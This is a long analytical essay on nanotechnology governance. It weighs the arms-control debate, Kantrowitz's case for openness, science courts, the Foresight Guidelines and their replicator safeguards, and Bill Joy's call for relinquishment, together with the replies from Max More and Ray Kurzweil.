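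These programs looked little like the 1991 scenario. Japan was one of the biggest spenders on civilian nanotechnology but had not been very active in military high technology, and the Pentagon was far ahead of everyone else. Civilian research fits Gubrud's expectations better. In 2003 the United States, Western Europe and Japan each spent roughly $700 million to $800 million of government money on nanotechnology, as did the rest of the world combined. If assemblers had been within reach, no region would have had an obvious head start.

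*Nanotechnology in a Globalized World* (Clunan, Rodine-Hardy and colleagues, 2014), a study carried out with the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, revisited the subject. More than 60 countries, including Nepal and Pakistan, had started national nanotechnology programs since 2001. The United States was still ahead, and China was improving. According to the study, President Vladimir Putin believed Russia needed an "innovation army" using nanotechnology to keep up in a new high-tech arms race. But Clunan and colleagues thought nanotechnology was unlikely to lead to new kinds of weapons of mass destruction, and expected any that did appear to be chemical or biological, as Howard had.

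They found almost no national or international rules specific to military nanotechnology, and recommended that US agencies work with other countries to create some. The absence of a treaty had not led to the disaster Gubrud described, but this is weak evidence against him because his argument begins with a machine that copies itself in minutes, which nobody has built.

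## Openness and self-regulation at the Foresight Institute

Treaties depend on governments, and most people around the Foresight Institute expected little good from governments. They hoped scientists and companies could make molecular manufacturing safe by working in public and following rules they wrote themselves. Arthur Kantrowitz, one of the institute's advisers, made the argument for working in public in a 1989 essay about military secrecy.

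### Kantrowitz's case against secrecy

Kantrowitz taught engineering at Dartmouth College and had chaired the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) takes its title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who thought secrecy was a dictatorship's best weapon and openness should be a democracy's. Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed to make public decisions. He accepted that openness also helps adversaries, but he claimed that during a long peacetime rivalry, a democracy developing military technology gains more from openness than its adversaries do. He did not object to keeping the positions of submarines secret.

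Kantrowitz started from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. He argued that people in a hierarchy rarely listen to a radically new idea until its inventor has won support elsewhere, and in a secret project there is almost nowhere else to go. Errors also last longer in secret projects. Anyone can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing someone important, but powerful people protect what he called "cherished" errors because their money, prestige or political position depends on them. In open science, critics attack such errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the same dispute becomes a political fight, even if everyone involved uses technical language. Secrecy does little harm when the project is a small improvement and the planners know roughly what to do, but it slows a large advance much more because a large advance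 involves many more mistakes.

Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts institutions. In 1982 President Reagan signed an executive order forbidding officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. Kantrowitz took this as a list of what officials actually use secrecy for. He argued that the abuse spreads as people see that it works and that nobody punishes it.

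Secrecy can help in a short emergency because the corruption takes time to spread. The United States created new scientific organizations at the start of the Second World War, and Kantrowitz thought the people who joined them would not have tolerated the use of secrecy for personal advancement. He was convinced the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old, well-developed secrecy system.

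His historical evidence was that technology developed fastest during the industrial revolution, in western Europe and America, where openness was greatest. Those places also had coal, capital and large markets, so the correlation is a poor guide to how much openness contributed. He admitted that researchers like himself are biased, because they owe their careers to publication.

### Open programs beside secret ones

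Kantrowitz wanted the government to fund "uncoupled open programs" rather than publish its secrets. These programs would be cheap, unclassified academic research on the scientific questions behind a classified project. The researchers would have no access to the classified work, so their choice of topics could not reveal any of it.

He had Reagan's missile defense in mind. The system would fail if an attacker could surround each warhead with decoys that the defense could not tell apart from it. The government kept research on such countermeasures secret, so the public could only listen to rival authorities make opposite claims about evidence it could not see. An open program could study the physics of telling decoys from warheads without revealing the design of any real decoy. Finding countermeasures that the defense could not handle would give critics a conclusive case, while finding none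 would strengthen the supporters' case.

Kantrowitz's precedent was cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected to academic research on codes. He worried that a handful of mathematicians would show other countries that their codes were insecure, and might help them make codes that even the agency could not break. Kantrowitz inferred that Inman believed a small open program would find things that the best secret programs of other governments would miss. If so, the American secret program was probably missing things too.

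This is a clever argument, and the United States later chose its main civilian cipher through an open international competition. But openness suits codes unusually well, because once researchers publish a better code, everyone can adopt it by changing some software and become harder to attack. Open research on replicators would probably improve both the defenses and the replicators, and installing the defenses would take time.

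A more general objection to the essay is that some organizations seem to do well in secret for a long time. Private companies rarely show anyone their products during development. The National Security Agency apparently knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, by the mid-1970s, well over a decade before academics published it. The agency had by then existed for more than 20 years, much longer than a short emergency.

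Kantrowitz asserted that the damage from secrecy keeps growing. If so, every secret program will eventually do more harm than good. But if the damage stays about the same from year to year, a government can reasonably accept it for as long as the secret is valuable enough. He did not measure the damage, and measuring it would be difficult because secrecy can also hide a program's failures.

Kantrowitz's exception for emergencies is also broader than it appears. A crash program in the last few years before the first assembler would resemble the wartime projects, since it would be new, urgent and full of people from open science. Drexler's suggestion that the leading force destroy its assembler records could also fall under the exception. Kantrowitz concluded that nanotechnology, like artificial intelligence and genetic engineering, had possible military uses comparable to nuclear weapons,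 and that people would need much more openness to live with it. He did not discuss whether the race to develop it might count as an emergency.

### Fact forums

Openness lets people see technical claims, but they still have to decide which ones to believe. Kantrowitz had proposed a remedy in 1967. Journalists called it the "science court", a name he disliked, and Drexler's fact forums are a version of it. Experts on opposite sides of a public dispute would question each other in front of judges with scientific training and no stake in the outcome. The judges would rule only on facts, such as how many cancers a certain amount of radiation would cause, and not on how many cancers a country should accept in return for electricity.

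*The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes what became of the idea. Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University who had made a similar proposal, joined Kantrowitz in promoting it. President Ford's administration set up a task force, and about 250 people attended a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, where the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the idea's best-known critic, ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the major scientific societies had endorsed it too. Jimmy Carter then became president, his advisers had other priorities, and the official trial never took place.

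Kantrowitz ran a few smaller science courts at Berkeley and Dartmouth. In one, experts debated whether chemicals leaking from an old dump had made people ill in Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. They left aside what anyone should do for the residents. Another considered whether Reagan's missile defense was feasible. The sessions were run more like college seminars than trials, and students, professors and members of the public came to watch.

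Mazur refereed the first stage of a similar exercise on the health effects of high-voltage power lines. Two scientists who thought the lines were dangerous gave him a list of factual claims, which he sent to their opponents. The opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The two scientists then rewrote the list, and the opponents found the new version much better. Both sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement with each other.

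Mazur concluded from these trials that separating facts from policy is easy in practice, and that opponents agree on much more than they expect. The remaining disagreements always required more data to resolve, so he would have dropped the judges and kept only a referee. He also found that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side needed prodding.

The published letters between Drexler and Smalley went much the same way without a referee. They cleared up the confusion about fingers but left a disagreement about chemistry that only experiments could settle. A forum might have reached that point in a week instead of more than two years, but Smalley's side was winning the contest for federal money and had little reason to attend. A forum would also have helped little with the most important policy question, whether any defense could stop replicators,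 because no one had experience with replicators or defenses against them.

### The Monterey workshop and its precedent

Foresight's most practical attempt at self-regulation began at a workshop in Monterey, California, on February 19–21, 1999, which it sponsored with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM), a nonprofit research foundation. According to the *Foresight Guidelines*, which came out of the workshop, the participants included Drexler, Christine Peterson, Ralph Merkle, James Bennett, Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker, Philippe Van Nedervelde, the law professor Glenn Reynolds and IMM's chairman, Neil Jacobstein, who did much of the later revision of the guidelines. Several of these people ran or advised the two sponsors, so the guidelines came from a small part of the field.

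The group was still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when Bill Joy's article appeared in April 2000 and made the dangers widely known. Foresight invited Joy to a discussion of the draft in May, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. In June the institute released version 3.7, the first public one.

The model was the rules that biologists had written for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from one organism to those of another. Reynolds (2003) recounts their history in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*. In the early 1970s Paul Berg planned an experiment with a tumor virus and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but postponed it after some colleagues feared that it could create an infectious cancer. In 1974 leading scientists called for a moratorium on the riskiest experiments, and most researchers observed it until a 1975 conference at Asilomar,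 California, produced detailed guidelines. The National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them as the fears proved exaggerated. Many private companies followed the rules voluntarily.

The encouraging example of recombinant DNA research fits Foresight's position rather badly. The biologists began with a moratorium, which Foresight's circle opposed for nanotechnology. The National Institutes of Health could also withhold money from anyone who broke its rules, which Foresight could not do. Jim Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, saw this difficulty. In *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the Foresight Institute's press release for version 3.7, he said that funding agencies, "even military ones", should require a pledge to follow the guidelines before paying for advanced work.

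The DNA rules also dealt only with accidents. While American biologists followed them, the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons program that no professional code could have stopped.

### Safeguards for replicators

The central rule of the guidelines is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Most of the other technical provisions support this rule, and engineers could comply with it in several ways.

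| Safeguard | How it would stop an escaped machine | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial fuel or "vitamins" | The machine needs a substance that does not exist in nature | Supply the substance, or redesign the machine to make it |
| Broadcast control | The machine carries no complete plan of itself and needs instructions from a transmitter | Build another transmitter, or add a memory and a computer |
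| Spread-out control paths | Parts do not work once someone separates them from the whole | Copy the design of the part and give it new controls |
| Termination date | The machine stops working at a set time | Remove or reset the clock |
| Encrypted blueprint | Copying errors turn the blueprint into nonsense | Find the key and write a new blueprint |

The encrypted blueprint is the least obvious of these. A copying error in an ordinary blueprint changes one small detail, and the altered machine might occasionally still work. Evolution depends on such survivors. If the designer encrypts the blueprint properly, one wrong bit in the stored copy scrambles a whole block when the machine decodes it. The chance that a scrambled block of 128 bits matches any particular useful one is less than one in 10^38, so the machine fails and leaves no altered descendants. But a machine that reads its own blueprint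 must carry the key, and a thief with good enough instruments could presumably find it.

The safeguards would give excellent protection against accidents. If three of them are independent and each fails in one escape out of a thousand, all three fail together in one out of a billion. The calculation doesn't apply if someone removes all three on purpose. The vitamins are the clearest example of a safeguard that could be defeated deliberately, because an assembler is meant to make almost any molecule, which could include the vitamins.

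Under the guidelines, developers would also keep audit trails of replication and make every replicating system traceable. Taking up Joy's idea, the group suggested that insurers could give discounts to developers who complied. Insurance is a sensible way to encourage care when a company might poison a river. It would work less well for gray goo, because neither insurers nor claimants would survive.

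### The 99.99% argument

The group preferred such rules to a ban. It wrote that a completely effective ban might avoid the dangers, but that one that was 99.99% effective "would result in development and deployment by the 0.01%" who evaded it. Reynolds later made the same argument with a figure of 99.999%, and added that the rogue states would then have a monopoly while everyone else lacked the means to respond.

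The percentages make the argument weaker than it needs to be. Governments were spending about $3 billion a year on nanotechnology by 2003, including ordinary materials research. If a ban stopped 99.99% of that spending, the evaders would have $300,000 a year, which might pay for two or three scientists and a microscope. Reynolds's version would leave them with $30,000. They would also have no published research to copy, so they might take centuries.

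The group should have worried about one determined government with a large hidden program. A ban that one such government evades is perhaps 90% effective. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that such evasion can happen, so the underlying fear was reasonable.

But a voluntary code would not stop a hidden government program either, since anyone willing to violate a treaty would be willing to ignore Foresight. The group's case for the code must therefore be that responsible developers would also have assemblers and could use them to defend everyone else. That argument depends on active shields, or at least on the threat of retaliation. If shields work, a ban that can be evaded is dangerous because it leaves the world without them. If they don't, such a ban at least reduces the number of people who could build a dangerous replicator and delays the rest, which a voluntary code does not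 do.

The group also considered adding molecular nanotechnology to the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It worried that this would put the United States and other countries that obey rules at a disadvantage, and that people would ignore rules they found too strict. It conceded that both sides had reasonable arguments and did not endorse any treaty.

### Openness for "responsible actors"

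The group distinguished products from the machinery that makes them. Anyone could have a product unless it threatened global security. Developers would restrict molecular manufacturing capability "whenever possible" to responsible actors who had agreed to the guidelines. If possible, governments, companies and individuals who refused to agree would find it harder to get patents, technology and customers. Developers would also guard their designs against theft.

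The guidelines would greatly restrict what people could build. They resemble Drexler's plan, in which the leading force would hand out limited assemblers and keep the unrestricted ones, but they put a club of developers in charge instead. They don't specify who would decide whether an applicant was responsible, or what would happen if two groups of members disagreed. A government that other members considered irresponsible would have a strong reason to build its own assembler in secret.

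The group wanted democracies to develop nanotechnology first, and it intended self-regulation to make the leading developers careful without slowing them down. In the press release, Merkle said that the safest approach was to develop nanotechnology in democratic countries under public oversight. He wanted vigorous research partly "to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes".

This does not directly contradict Kantrowitz, who wanted the public to have the information it needs to make decisions, which need not include working blueprints. But it requires trusting the members, who would hold the designs, certify one another and stand to profit from the result. They could come to cherish an error almost as easily as people in a government laboratory could.

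### Reynolds on prohibition, military control and light regulation

Reynolds defended the guidelines by comparing three possible policies. He had helped to write them, so he was not an impartial judge.

He thought prohibition would fail for reasons much like Drexler's: nobody could draw a sensible line, and inspectors would find no signs of a secret project. He wrote that telltale equipment would appear as the technology matured, but too late for a ban. That conclusion was hasty, because Gubrud had shown that mass production of weapons would be the hardest stage to hide, and controls could still do a lot of good at that stage.

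Reynolds's second policy was to keep the research inside the military. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some American nuclear information is "born classified", or secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. He describes a small company with no government contracts that applied for a patent and learned that its invention contained a highly classified idea. Its executives needed security clearances to keep using their own invention. In 1953 a physicist who had left the nuclear program wrote to ask for a safe for his new calculations. This caused an uproar because he had no clearance and could not get one, so he had broken the law by doing the calculations.

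These stories show that the system was absurd in marginal cases, but not that it failed. Reynolds's better points are about nanotechnology itself. Many more people could do the research than could build a reactor, so secrecy would be harder to keep. Fewer people would test military designs, so the designs would be less reliable. The Pentagon might also control treatments for cancer and old age, which it could offer to its political friends. He admitted that military control was less dangerous than prohibition in one respect, because the country would at least have the technology if a rival developed it.

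That left modest regulation combined with civilian research. Reynolds wanted safety rules for laboratories that worked with replicators. He also considered export controls and licenses for the riskiest work, though he expected determined people to get around both. He put more faith in professional ethics, which lawyers call "soft law". Researchers who share a norm watch one another and may notice misconduct that no official would see. He warned that strict rules can backfire, citing the US workplace safety agency, which had to regulate so severely that it had managed to control only ten toxic substances.

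Reynolds called the biotechnology rules the most successful example of technology control in the last century. They worked well at preventing accidents, but he also wrote that the real problem with nanotechnology was "not accident, but abuse". Researchers are quite good at noticing a colleague's careless laboratory, but they can do little about a government whose researchers all share its aims. Reynolds found it comforting that many countries had owned biological weapons for decades without using them much. But germs are slow and hard to aim, so armies have had less reason to use them than they might have to use replicators.

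### Lessons from September 11

Foresight took up the problem of abuse more seriously after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Nanotechnology*, a fundraising letter to the institute's members, Drexler (2001) drew six lessons from the attacks. He admitted that the guidelines "primarily address accidents" and said it was time to start on the harder problem of abuse.

One of his lessons was that openness works. Passengers on the fourth hijacked plane learned what had happened to the others and attacked the hijackers. Drexler wrote that in under two hours they had solved the problem of airliners hitting buildings, "open source style", by sharing information and acting without pay. He hoped for a similar defense against nanotechnology, with no central command. But the passengers could fight with whatever was on the plane, while people facing replicators would need machines designed and built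 beforehand. Openness had also helped the hijackers, who learned to fly at ordinary American flight schools.

He also concluded that development should go faster, because general technology would improve with time and make a secret project smaller, cheaper and easier to hide. This makes some sense, but a few paragraphs later he wrote that it would take "years, even decades" to work out how to prevent abuse and to get governments to adopt the plans. If that was right, faster development would leave less time for that work.

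Drexler thought officials could at best carry out policies that other people had prepared, so the work of preparing them fell to Foresight's members. As an example of poor official thinking, he pointed out that airport security now confiscated sharp objects but let passengers keep eyeglasses, which anyone could break and use as a blade. A donor had offered to match members' gifts to Foresight up to $35,000.

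### Open-source nanotechnology

Peterson coined the phrase "open source" in February 1998 for software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. At a Foresight conference in November 2000, Bryan Bruns, a consulting sociologist in Thailand, proposed treating nanotechnology the same way. He reasoned in *Open Sourcing Nanotechnology Research and Development* that programs would control what the machines built, so most of what programmers had learned about sharing code would apply.

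He argued that openness would serve safety as well as progress, because more people would find faults in a design and outsiders could check that its safeguards were there. He did not think secrecy would last long in any case. He conceded that open designs might spread dangerous knowledge faster and more widely, and make safety features easier to remove. To reduce these risks, he suggested licenses requiring users to keep the safeguards, and he considered keeping an assembler's innermost controls closed while leaving the programs that ran on top of them open.

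The licenses would bind honest companies, but the threat of a copyright claim is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. The comparison with software also overlooks timing. Programmers can repair a flaw after the first attacks and send the fix to millions of computers within hours, whereas a first attack with nanotechnology might be too destructive for a later fix to help. Open publication would help defenders most in the years before anyone could build the machines, when it could warn them of a weakness before attackers were able to exploit it.

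Foresight's own readers were unsure about open-source nanotechnology. Gary Gunderson wrote, in the Foresight Institute's *Open-Sourcing Nanotechnology*, that the claim of a net gain in safety "deserves further scrutiny". Linux Today's *Two on Open Source Nanotechnology* carried a more enthusiastic extract from the website Betterhumans, whose writer called a moratorium "quite simply, dumb" and wanted the field's founders to choose open source. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, because a design that anyone can download cannot be restricted to responsible actors.

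### Scorecards, and the gap Rothblatt found

By 2004 Drexler had turned from free-floating assemblers to nanofactories, and Jacobstein rewrote the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* to match. Version 4, from October 2004, starts from the position that molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines. Developers would avoid them except in "approved and controlled circumstances". Jacobstein also added an argument against treaties on the technology as a whole. He reasoned that molecular manufacturing was a way of making things, so it resembled chemistry more than chemical weapons, though a treaty on particular weapons might be appropriate.

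He turned the rules into three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments, on which users would rate their own compliance with each item from 0 to 5. A few of the rules matter far more than the others, but the total weights them all equally. The company card has eight items and a maximum score of 40, so a company that built wild replicators could fail several of the replicator items and still report a respectable total if it scored perfectly on the rest.

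Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and satellite entrepreneur, made a related complaint in a July 2005 lecture, published in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* in 2006. She noted that users had no guidance on what to do with their scores. She also doubted that rules could be both specific and minimal, since officials' attempts to cover every case are what make American federal regulations so long. And although the drafters considered self-replication unnecessary, nearly half of their rules were about it.

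She objected mainly to the central rule, which prohibits every replicator that works outside a controlled environment, including any that could help after a disaster or fight hostile replicators. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, responding to her, thought that defenders unable to copy themselves would probably be enough at first, but that eventually only replicating ones could get everywhere in time. He acknowledged that such a system could attack what it was meant to protect.

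Rothblatt proposed closing the gap with a treaty organization called IntelRep, modeled on Intelsat, the international body that ran communications satellites. IntelRep would have the exclusive right to make self-replicating machines. Every country could own a share, laboratories in three parts of the world would compete, and members would prosecute anyone who broke the monopoly. The organization would fund itself by selling products. She imagined that the exclusive rights might be worth $100 billion and that the organization could sell shares to the public.

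Unlike Foresight's guidelines, shared ownership would give countries a reason to join instead of racing. The profit motive is harder to defend. Rothblatt wanted it so that managers would take risks instead of behaving like bureaucrats, but caution might be preferable in the managers of the world's only replicator laboratories. She also wanted the consent of everyone at risk, yet she would have let the treaty take effect with only a few signatures.

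Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, moved closer to her position. She and Gubrud were among those who had commented on the previous version. The new draft defines an autonomous replicator as one that carries both the equipment and the instructions to copy itself. Jacobstein saw no need for such replicators, but he accepted that replicators dependent on outside instructions or special materials might one day monitor the environment and respond to attacks. He now thought that a skilled and determined enemy could get around most safeguards, so the world might need an "immune system" as well as safeguards.

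The dependence that makes such defenders safe would also put them at a disadvantage against hostile replicators, which would not share it. An enemy could jam the transmitter that sends the defenders' instructions, and defenders that need an artificial vitamin could multiply only where someone had already spread it.

The drafters had hoped that the organizations paying for the research would adopt the guidelines. Jacobstein wrote that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". In his history of the document, he mentions many reviewers, conferences and drafts, but no funding agency that had made compliance a condition of its grants.

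## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies

The Foresight Institute's guidelines assumed that somebody would develop molecular manufacturing. Bill Joy argued that people should give up some of the research altogether, and he reached a far larger audience than the institute ever had. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us* appeared in the April 2000 issue of Wired, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology. Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of technology.

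### From a hotel bar to the atomic bomb

In the autumn of 1998 Joy ran into Ray Kurzweil in the bar of a conference hotel. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle was replying that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, and hearing it from an inventor he respected unsettled him. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and one passage troubled Joy more than the rest.

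In the passage's scenario, machines come to do everything better than people. Either people let the machines make more and more decisions, until nobody can safely switch them off, or a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. Readers learn only when they turn the page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but thought the reasoning deserved an answer. Quoting him was brave and probably unwise. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported in March that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had already seized on the quotation. Joy later told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he wished web readers of the essay could tell more easily which words were his.

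Joy based his timetable on progress in computer chips. He had expected it to slow around 2010, but in 1999 he heard that molecular electronics was practical and came to think it could continue for another 30 years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles 20 times in 30 years, which gives his figure of a million-fold improvement by 2030. He thought this might be enough for a machine as intelligent as a person, and that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He had presented a shorter version of the argument to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, and its bulletin printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000).

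Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as GNR because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ, a replicator or a robot that builds robots could go on multiplying after its maker had lost control of it. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programs had tended to need large facilities. He thought GNR weapons would need none of these. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing GNR for profit and had no financial reason to publicize the dangers. He concluded that individuals would soon be capable of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

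So far, knowledge alone has not been enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill, apparently because it had used a vaccine strain. It did far more harm with nerve gas, which doesn't replicate. Joy was describing where he thought the technology was heading, but the skill to use a file is much harder to copy than the file itself.

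His point about numbers is stronger. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that offense has the advantage because defense has to be perfect. Suppose that one person in ten million would release a plague if he could. In 2000, that would have been about 600 people, and a defense that stops 99% of attacks would let about six through. If only one person in a hundred has the means, there are six attackers, and the same defense has a 94% chance of stopping them all. Without limits on access, the defense would have to stop 99.99% of attacks to do as well. Yet Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous result. Limits on access would do less to prevent that, because the business would presumably have permission.

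Much of the essay is about the physicists who built the atomic bomb. They began because Hitler might get one first, and they carried on after Germany had surrendered. Before the first test, they worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. By Joy's account, a revised calculation put the danger at three in a million, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, still arranged for a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico. Joy thought the physicists most likely continued because of momentum. He thought GNR researchers had less excuse, since they were not at war.

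After the war, American officials proposed giving control of atomic energy to an international agency. The plan failed, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy called the original proposal a form of relinquishment, but that is a loose use of the word, because the agency would have continued the dangerous work and nobody would have given up the knowledge. His history shows that a project becomes harder to stop as it nears success. It is weaker evidence that stopping early would have prevented the arms race, since the Soviet Union had started its own bomb project during the war and had spies in the American one.

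Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment, space colonization and active shields. Colonizing space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the dangers with them. Shields seemed to him at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He therefore called relinquishment the only realistic alternative, but he judged it by an easier standard than shields, which he rejected because they could not be perfect. He was satisfied that verifying a ban was a problem but "not an unsolvable one".

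### What Joy proposed and what he left out

Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He had several measures in mind:

1. a system of verification similar to the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering activity online as well as physical facilities
2. openness from companies about their work, with new kinds of protection for their intellectual property to make this acceptable
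3. a code of conduct for scientists and engineers, resembling the Hippocratic oath, under which they would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction and would report violations even at high personal cost
4. the abolition of nuclear weapons, or a reduction to 100 worldwide, partly to build up a habit of giving up dangerous technologies

Joy did not say which research should stop, writing only of "certain GNR technologies." He offered no test of which were too dangerous, no body to apply the test and no penalty for cheating. He also did not say whether research on defenses could continue. These omissions matter for a field like molecular electronics, which Joy expected to bring assemblers closer but which also promised the faster computers that companies like his own wanted to sell. He told Reiss that including solutions would have made the essay less striking. He had published a short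 list of suggestions in the Washington Post soon after the essay, and wished it had received more attention.

Joy's favorite precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, on the reasoning that they take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so creating them would mainly help weaker enemies. This reasoning applies rather well to replicators. But the United States gave up only the weapons, and its scientists went on studying germs. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and continued its secret program. The treaty also had no inspectors. Governments were still negotiating a way to verify it when Joy wrote, and the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The 1993 chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, but they deal mainly with weapons stocks and chemical plants. Joy wanted a verification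 system for much of high technology, although governments had not managed to create one for biological weapons.

Joy's fear of small groups seems to make this problem worse, since an inspector can visit a company much more easily than a lone attacker. But in a sensible version of the proposal, inspectors would watch large laboratories to keep their results from reaching people the inspectors can't find. A small group may be able to use dangerous knowledge that it could never have produced. Kaczynski would not have invented a replicator alone, and if no university or company ever works out how to build one, people like him have nothing to copy. Joy never spelled this out, although he came close when he wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied once they are out. The argument works only for knowledge that doesn't exist yet, so it applies much better to assemblers than to disease.

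### Max More on feasibility and the cost in lives

Max More, the founder of the Extropians' journal, replied in May with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He also complained that Joy had not done his reading. This was a little unfair, since Joy had discussed both of Drexler's popular books, and More himself misreported whose conversation Joy had overheard in the bar.

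Max More argued that six billion people, many of them desperately in need of what these technologies could offer, would never agree to go without them. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. But in 2000, 55 years after Hiroshima, only about eight countries had nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them. Controls can evidently keep the number of holders small, even if they can't keep it at zero. This is much less reassuring for replicators than for nuclear weapons, because a single escape could be disastrous.

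His moral argument was that delay kills people. He called aging and death the "serial extinction" of humanity. He accused Joy of rigging the argument, as Pascal had in his wager on the existence of God, by counting the danger of extinction and ignoring what people would lose by avoiding it.

The deaths caused by delay can be compared with the risk of extinction. About 50 million people died each year around 2000. Suppose, very generously to More, that the new technologies would have prevented all those deaths and that relinquishment delayed the technologies by ten years. The delay would lead to 500 million deaths, equal to about a twelfth of the people then alive. Counting only those people, the delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. Joy cited an estimate of at least 30% by the philosopher John Leslie.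 If that was right, and relinquishment could have removed a third of the risk, it would have saved more lives than it lost, even under assumptions this favorable to More.

Max More thought relinquishment could remove almost none of the danger. He put the chances of global relinquishment at practically zero, and expected a partial version to disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and the authoritarian. Most of the moral disagreement is therefore about whether relinquishment would work. But More also wrote that even if it did improve the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for someone who values the unfettered search for knowledge. He was entitled to take that risk for himself, but it's harder to see why everyone else should take it too.

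More's third objection was that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. He left it for another article, though it may be the best of the three. Joy admitted that verification would take away some of people's privacy and freedom of action. But in 2003 he told Reiss that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their civil liberties. Presumably he thought a government unable to limit the weapons would end up watching everyone who might use them. Relinquishment would direct most of the surveillance at laboratories, while unrestricted development might direct it at the whole population. Both prospects are unattractive, but More considered only the dangers of relinquishment.

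Max More had little to say about small groups. He wanted open societies to develop the technology faster so that they could defend themselves, but he did not answer Joy's reasons for thinking that defense would fail. He also hoped people would use new technology to refine their own emotions and free themselves from destructive impulses, but the people Joy feared seem unlikely to choose to do so.

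### Kurzweil's narrower restrictions

Kurzweil agreed with Joy more than most critics did. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible. He objected to Joy's remedy, which he took to be a halt to broad fields such as nanotechnology.

He argued that nanotechnology was the inevitable result of a trend toward smaller devices in every branch of industry. He said that many separate projects were pursuing it and that any country that dropped out would commit economic suicide. He quoted Kaczynski's argument that modern technology is a single system and that nobody can keep the good parts while discarding the bad. He warned that a broad ban would push the work underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and give terrorists a monopoly on deadly expertise.

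The claim about terrorists has the same weakness as the Foresight group's 99.99% argument, since people who evaded a broad ban would have little money and no new research to copy. Kurzweil's argument about economic competition was stronger. If one country stopped its research while others continued openly, terrorists could still copy published work, and the country that had stopped would know less about how to respond.

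He also claimed that the pace of fundamental change doubles about every decade, so that the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The figure follows if the first decade runs at twice that rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times. If he was right, a ban would be extremely hard to maintain, but so would the regulation he recommended, because officials would have to keep up with the same changes.

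Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would not build machines that replicate in the natural environment, which the Foresight guidelines already ruled out, or machines that carry their own instructions for replication. They would use Merkle's version of broadcast control instead. This proposal was much more definite than anything in Joy's essay, but may not have contradicted the essay, since Joy had not asked to abolish whole fields. According to a report relayed by the Foresight Institute, Joy said at the Pop!Tech conference in 2000 that people had misread him as wanting to ban some types of research, and that he was only asking for common sense. But his critics could fairly reply that "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" sounds like such a ban.

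Fine-grained rules bind only engineers who accept them. To deal with everyone else, Kurzweil relied on defenses and computer-assisted police surveillance. He was reassured by the record of computer viruses, which replicate and can be written by anyone. He estimated that the damage they did was less than a tenth of 1% of the benefits of computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that viruses don't kill anyone. Because they are rarely deadly, he wrote, more people release them and the authorities respond less vigorously, so a lethal threat would meet a far stronger response.

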